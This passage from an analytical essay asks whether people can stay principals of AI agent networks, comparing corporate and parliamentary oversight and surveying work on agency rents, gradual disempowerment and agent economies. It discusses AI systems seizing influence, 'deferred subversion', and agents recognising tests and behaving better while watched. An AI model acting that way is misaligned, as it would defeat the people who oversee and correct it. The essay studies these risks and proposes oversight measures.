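3. Networks of AI agents resemble these organisations in the respects that matter.
4. So people can remain principals of agent networks.

The first claim is hard to dispute. It is less clear that shareholders and voters actually control the people who act for them, or that software resembles a company or a ministry closely enough for the comparison to hold.

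### Owners who don't control

In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described a new condition in the largest American corporations, in which no owner was dominant and people other than the owners largely held control. Their favourite example was the telephone company AT&T. Later historians questioned how general the pattern was. Cheffins and Bank reviewed that work in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* (2009) and found great variety, but still considered the separation of ownership and control a suitable reference point for American companies.

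Small owners leave control to others because investigating the company themselves would cost more than they would gain. Suppose a better chief executive would add €100 million to a company's value, and an investigation to find that out would cost €1 million. The owners as a group should pay for it. But someone with one share in every 10,000 would gain only €10,000, so she has no reason to pay for it alone. Only an investor with more than 1% of the shares would gain more than the investigation costs.

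Berle and Means thought that shareholders who had given up control of a company had also weakened their claim to have it run for them alone, and that obligations to the wider community might come first. Someone who collects what her AI agents earn without directing them could likewise have a weaker claim to have them serve only her.

By the five conditions, a typical shareholder is a principal over very little of what the company does. She didn't set its goals, and she is liable for its debts only up to the amount she invested. But she gets audited accounts, can sell her shares, and can replace the board if enough other shareholders join her.

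### How voters keep ministers answerable

Voters have a longer chain below them. In *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, Strøm (2000) describes parliamentary government as a series of delegations, from voters to members of parliament, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, from the cabinet to individual ministers, and from ministers to civil servants. Each agent is accountable to whoever delegated to it. By the minimal definition, a system is parliamentary if a majority in parliament can vote the cabinet out. In Strøm's ideal version, every agent answers to just one principal, so everyone knows who can dismiss whom. D, by contrast, is subject to the broker, its own developer and the makers of its tools.

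Principals in such a chain can control their agents before delegating, by choosing them carefully and setting terms that give both sides similar interests. They can also do so afterwards, through reports from the agents and outside bodies that report problems. Parliamentary systems depend more on choosing agents carefully beforehand. Parties observe politicians for years before making them ministers, and belonging to the same party gives people along the chain similar aims.

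The same controls exist in companies, and Ana could have a version of each:

| Control | Company | Parliamentary government | Ana's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Shareholders elect a board, which hires managers | Parties vet candidates and voters choose | Tests and references before hiring |
| Reporting | Annual accounts | Ministers answer questions in parliament | Logs and signed reports |
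| Audit | Outside accountants | A national audit office | Random samples, independent checkers |
| Rival agents | Other managers and takeover bidders | The opposition | Agents from other developers |
| Dismissal | The board replaces the chief executive | Elections and votes of no confidence | Cancelling mandates |

These checks depend on somebody following the work of government and on voters hearing about it, but voters don't have to follow it themselves. An opposition politician reads the audit report because she wants the minister's job, and a journalist reads it because a scandal sells newspapers. One investigation can inform millions of people, which solves much of the small shareholder's problem.

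So shareholders and voters seem to be principals in a meaningful but limited sense. They decide who acts for them and in what general direction, but only as a group and often years late. Ana can dismiss A by herself, which no voter can do to a minister. But opposition politicians expose a minister's mistakes to win elections, and nobody has that reason to expose A's. If a million people used the same assistant, a consumer organisation could test it for all of them, and Ana's position would be closer to a voter's.

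People have also had a long time to develop these institutions, and no one has comparable experience with chains of AI agents. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (Strøm, Müller and Bergman, 2003) compares all 17 West European parliamentary democracies from 1945 onwards.

### Would a cleverer agent be a worse one?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that AI agents pose ordinary agency problems. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he responds to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who fears that AI will become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. Companies would pursue profit by manipulating customers, and police would reduce complaints instead of crime. People would gradually lose any real influence over society's direction. Some systems might also seek influence for themselves, and could eventually seize it suddenly.

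Hanson sees this as a claim about agency rents, the extra gains that agents make because their principals can't observe everything the agents know and do. He expects these rents to grow roughly in step with the value of the work. Economists' models usually assume that agents are already perfectly rational, and the losses in these models are still modest. He imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to run the kingdom, and suspects that cleverer advisers would leave the child better off. He says that anyone who thinks AI is different has to show why.

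Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined whether economic research supports Hanson's view. They searched the literature, asked several specialists in contract theory, and found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Another reader asked Hanson for such models and reported that none of the three papers he linked to contained one. Most principal-agent models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that courts enforce the contract.

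The assumption that both sides know every possible action matters a great deal, because people who worry about capable AI mostly worry that it will think of an action the principal hasn't. In such a model, a perfectly rational agent is only very good at choosing among actions both sides already know. Hanson replied that one could dismiss any theory by complaining about its assumptions, and that real principals overlook things all the time. That's true, but the economists whom Carlier and Davidson consulted doubted that a model would help here. In a model where the agent has a disastrous option the principal hasn't thought of, disaster follows almost automatically.

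Hanson and Christiano also measure different things. Suppose Ana's agents produce €100 of value and keep €10, so she gets €90. Later they produce €1,000 and keep €500. Ana now gets more than five times as much, so by Hanson's standard she is much better off, but the agents' share has risen from 10% to 50%. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario didn't need unusually high rents, and that the main loss came later, when AI systems used what they had accumulated to shape the future. Models of agency measure only what agents gain, so they leave out how agents later use it.

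Carlier and Davidson conclude that existing models neither refute Christiano's view nor give it much support. They consider enforceable contracts plausible while AI systems are about as clever as people, or if other powerful systems enforce them. Shahidi and Rusak, who study the economics of AI agents, even expect agents to make enforcement cheaper. The assumption that contracts can be enforced fails if institutions become too weak to punish an AI system.

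Others also think the economic framework is useful. Kolt considers agency theory and agency law robust tools for many of the problems that AI agents raise. Rauba and colleagues argue that AI researchers have recently invented names for behaviours that economists had already defined. One such name is "deferred subversion", which describes an agent that postpones working against its principal.

Hanson's view fits today's booking agents quite well, because a court can reach the companies that own them. His example of a child ruler is less convincing as evidence about far more capable systems. To learn anything from such rulers, we would have to compare how often advisers deposed children with how often they deposed adults. Unlike Ana, who won't catch up with her agents, the child will grow up in a few years, and he has relatives and rival nobles about as clever as the advisers.

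### Replacing the staff with software

The controls on companies and ministries were designed for people, who work slowly. A clerk who makes 40 bookings a day makes about 2,600 between quarterly board meetings. Agents that make 40 bookings a minute reach that number in 65 minutes, so the board would have to meet about every hour to stop a mistake after the same number of bookings. Automatic limits that somebody has chosen in advance have to replace most of that review.

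Dismissal and rivalry also depend on the replacement being different. A new minister has had a different career from the old one and has different friends. If Ana dismisses B and hires another copy of the same model, she will probably get the same mistakes, and even another developer's model may share some of them.

Organisations also rely on their staff to refuse bad orders or tell outsiders about them. Suppose a fraud needs 50 employees to cooperate, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one reports it. If 50 copies of one model do the work and all react the same way, the chance is still 2%. Developers could train agents to report wrongdoing more readily, but the agents might then disclose Ana's private affairs because of a misunderstanding. Developers would also be deciding which kinds of wrongdoing agents should report.

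In other ways, software should be easier to control than people. An agent system can keep a complete record of its messages and payments, whereas nobody records a minister's conversation at dinner. Researchers can also examine part of what happens inside a model while it works.

The greatest advantage in controlling AI agents is probably that tests can be repeated. A parliamentary committee can't rerun a minister's decision without the lobbyist in the room. If a commission raises the chance that C recommends a hotel from 50% to 60%, B can usually detect the effect with just under 400 test requests with the commission and as many without it.

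However, only those with access to an agent's logs and model have these advantages. A company that runs its own agents can read every log and repeat any test, so it may control them better than its employees. Ana can't see C's logs or look inside its model. Tests can also mislead if an agent recognises them and behaves better than usual. The comparison with organisations therefore applies best to owners with technical staff and least to a customer at the end of a chain of agents run by strangers.

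### When institutions no longer need people

All these controls depend on courts, auditors and parliaments that serve people. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions have served people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers. These people can strike, resign or refuse to serve, so institutions have to keep them reasonably content. If AI does the work, institutions lose that reason to serve people.

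On this account, people could lose control without a sudden takeover or any AI system seeking power. They would lose their wages and their part in economic decisions, while AI came to produce most of what they read and watch. Officials would rely on AI to write and apply the law, and the state might become very efficient but have little democratic participation. These changes would reinforce one another. People who lost income, for instance, would have less political influence to protect what they had left.

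Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, turns part of this argument into a bargaining model. People and an AI divide one unit of resources. If people get a share $x$, their benefit is

$$1-e^{-sx}$$

where $s$ measures how productive the resources are. Before AI, people had everything ($x=1$) and $s$ was 1. They are therefore as well off as before when $sx=1$, which means that they need a share of $1/s$. If AI makes resources five times as productive, they need only a fifth.

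Would an AI with goals of its own, and no concern for people, leave them that fifth? Suppose it could produce a fraction $\theta$ of its full output without human help. It gains from cooperating only if the share it keeps, $1-x$, is greater than $\theta$. A bargain that leaves people better off than before is therefore possible only if

$$\theta < 1-\frac{1}{s}$$

This assumes that people need no more than $1/s$ of the resources to keep doing their part of the work. With $s=5$, the limit is 0.8. At $\theta=0.9$, the AI would leave people at most a tenth, which gives them about 62% of their former benefit. They might still accept, because a peaceful agreement could be better for both sides than conflict, but they would have been better off without the AI.

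Once the AI needs no help, people can protect themselves only by threatening it with losses. With $s=5$, they must be able to destroy more than a fifth of its potential output. A threat of fixed size becomes a smaller fraction of that output as the AI produces more.

Enough concern for people would solve the problem in the model. But Mohseni finds that if variants that keep more resources spread faster, this concern lasts only while somebody reliably penalises the variants that lack it. For example, customers could leave them or developers could retire them. This is the same kind of control as dismissing a bad manager, applied to a whole population of AI systems.

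The model assumes that AI becomes more independent of people as it becomes more capable, so it doesn't show that this will happen. It also treats AI as a party with its own goals. If AI remains a tool, that party is instead whoever controls it, and the danger is that a few people will no longer need everyone else.

### What critics say

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes, makes that point against Kulveit and colleagues. If human labour becomes worthless, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them. Leaders with truthful AI advisers would learn that they were losing control, and only a few governments and companies would have to agree on a response. The notes estimate that, if researchers solve alignment, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration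 of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Even if a few owners and officials remain principals, everyone else may have lost that role. Ownership also gives limited protection. Berle and Means described owners who received the profits but had little say, and property rights have value only while a state enforces them. Relying on truthful advisers has a similar problem, because an assistant that faithfully does what its developer or a ministry wants may not tell citizens what they need to know.

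*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of corporation through which AI agents would act, answers the worry about disempowerment by pointing out that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. This is a strong reply for the next few years. Over a longer period, it assumes that governments would keep respecting votes even if they didn't need the voters, which is part of what is in dispute.

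Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. The expectation of powerful AI could itself cause a sudden upheaval, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank. These possibilities make a smooth decline less likely, but resistance doesn't always succeed. Strikes work because employers need their workers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of power.

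Dependence on people may also last longer than they expect. Mohseni cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. Computing power is limited, so it may make economic sense to reserve it for the most valuable tasks and hire people for the rest. Smith allows for an exception if the energy and land people live on would be worth more if used for computing. Another objection Mohseni cites is Barnett's point that an AI that doesn't need people also has less reason to harm them.

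### What a slow check costs

Competition might stop many owners from keeping people involved, even if they want to. If one company's agents answer an enquiry within a minute and its rival waits overnight for a director's approval, the rival will lose some customers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that a milder version will come first, as teams of people and AI compete with people working alone. If the teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, economically and culturally important work will drift away from those values even though people still take part in it.

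The strength of this pressure depends on who bears the losses from mistakes. Suppose careful companies have a person approve every large commitment and grow by 7% a year. Fast companies skip the approval and grow by 10%, but each year 3% of them collapse because of mistakes that a person would have caught. As a group, the fast companies then grow by 6.7% a year, slightly less than the careful ones. If they can shift enough of the damage to customers that only 1.5% collapse each year, the group grows by about 8.4%. If the two groups start out equal in size, the fast companies will then make up 56% of the total after 20 years.

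In this example, the careful companies lose business slowly, which leaves time for new laws. In a market where the first answer wins the whole contract, careful companies could disappear within months. Making companies liable for their own mistakes would help human checks survive, but only if the checks catch mistakes. An owner can also keep control with less delay by setting limits beforehand and examining samples afterwards.

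A rule that applies to everyone removes the disadvantage. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) borrows several such rules from constitutional government. People would have to be able to override AI decisions in high-stakes fields, and AI might be barred entirely from some decisions, such as criminal sentences and asylum claims. Independent oversight bodies could demand evidence. Sunset clauses would end an AI system's authority on a set date unless someone renewed it. Renewal could become a formality, though. A government that fears falling behind another country also has the same motive to weaken the rules as a company that fears a competitor.

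### Putting a border around agent markets

A different approach is to limit how far trouble among agents can spread. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. Its permeability is how much it and the human economy can affect each other. The researchers expect a vast and highly permeable agent economy to arise by accident unless somebody designs it differently.

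Their warning example is the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. Those trading programs were much simpler than today's agents. In a permeable market, a similar chain reaction among booking or purchasing agents could reach ordinary businesses before anyone understood what was happening.

One way to reduce permeability is to give agents their own currency. Suppose Ana and another customer both want the same hotel in the same week. The other customer's agent could give way in return for some of this currency from Ana's agent, then spend it later on something its owner cares about more, all without using ordinary money. Regulators could limit exchanges of the currency for euros or dollars, and people could oversee large ones. This separation might also ease the worry about accumulated rents, since agents couldn't easily turn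 their earnings into land or data centres.

The border between the agents' currency and the euro also restricts ordinary trade, because hotels want euros. *Virtual Agent Economies* concedes that a completely sealed economy would be useless. Suppose a market may convert at most €1 million a day. A crash inside it could then drain no more than that each day through the exchange, but the limit would also allow only 62 bookings of €16,000 on an ordinary day. A higher limit would allow more trade but also larger losses through the exchange. People would also have to run the exchange, and existing financial rules would have to change.

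No single company can create the border, because its permeability depends on what all the companies do. An assistant company that kept its agents inside the border would have fewer hotels to offer than a competitor that didn't, and Ana, who wants somewhere people will like, might well choose the competitor.
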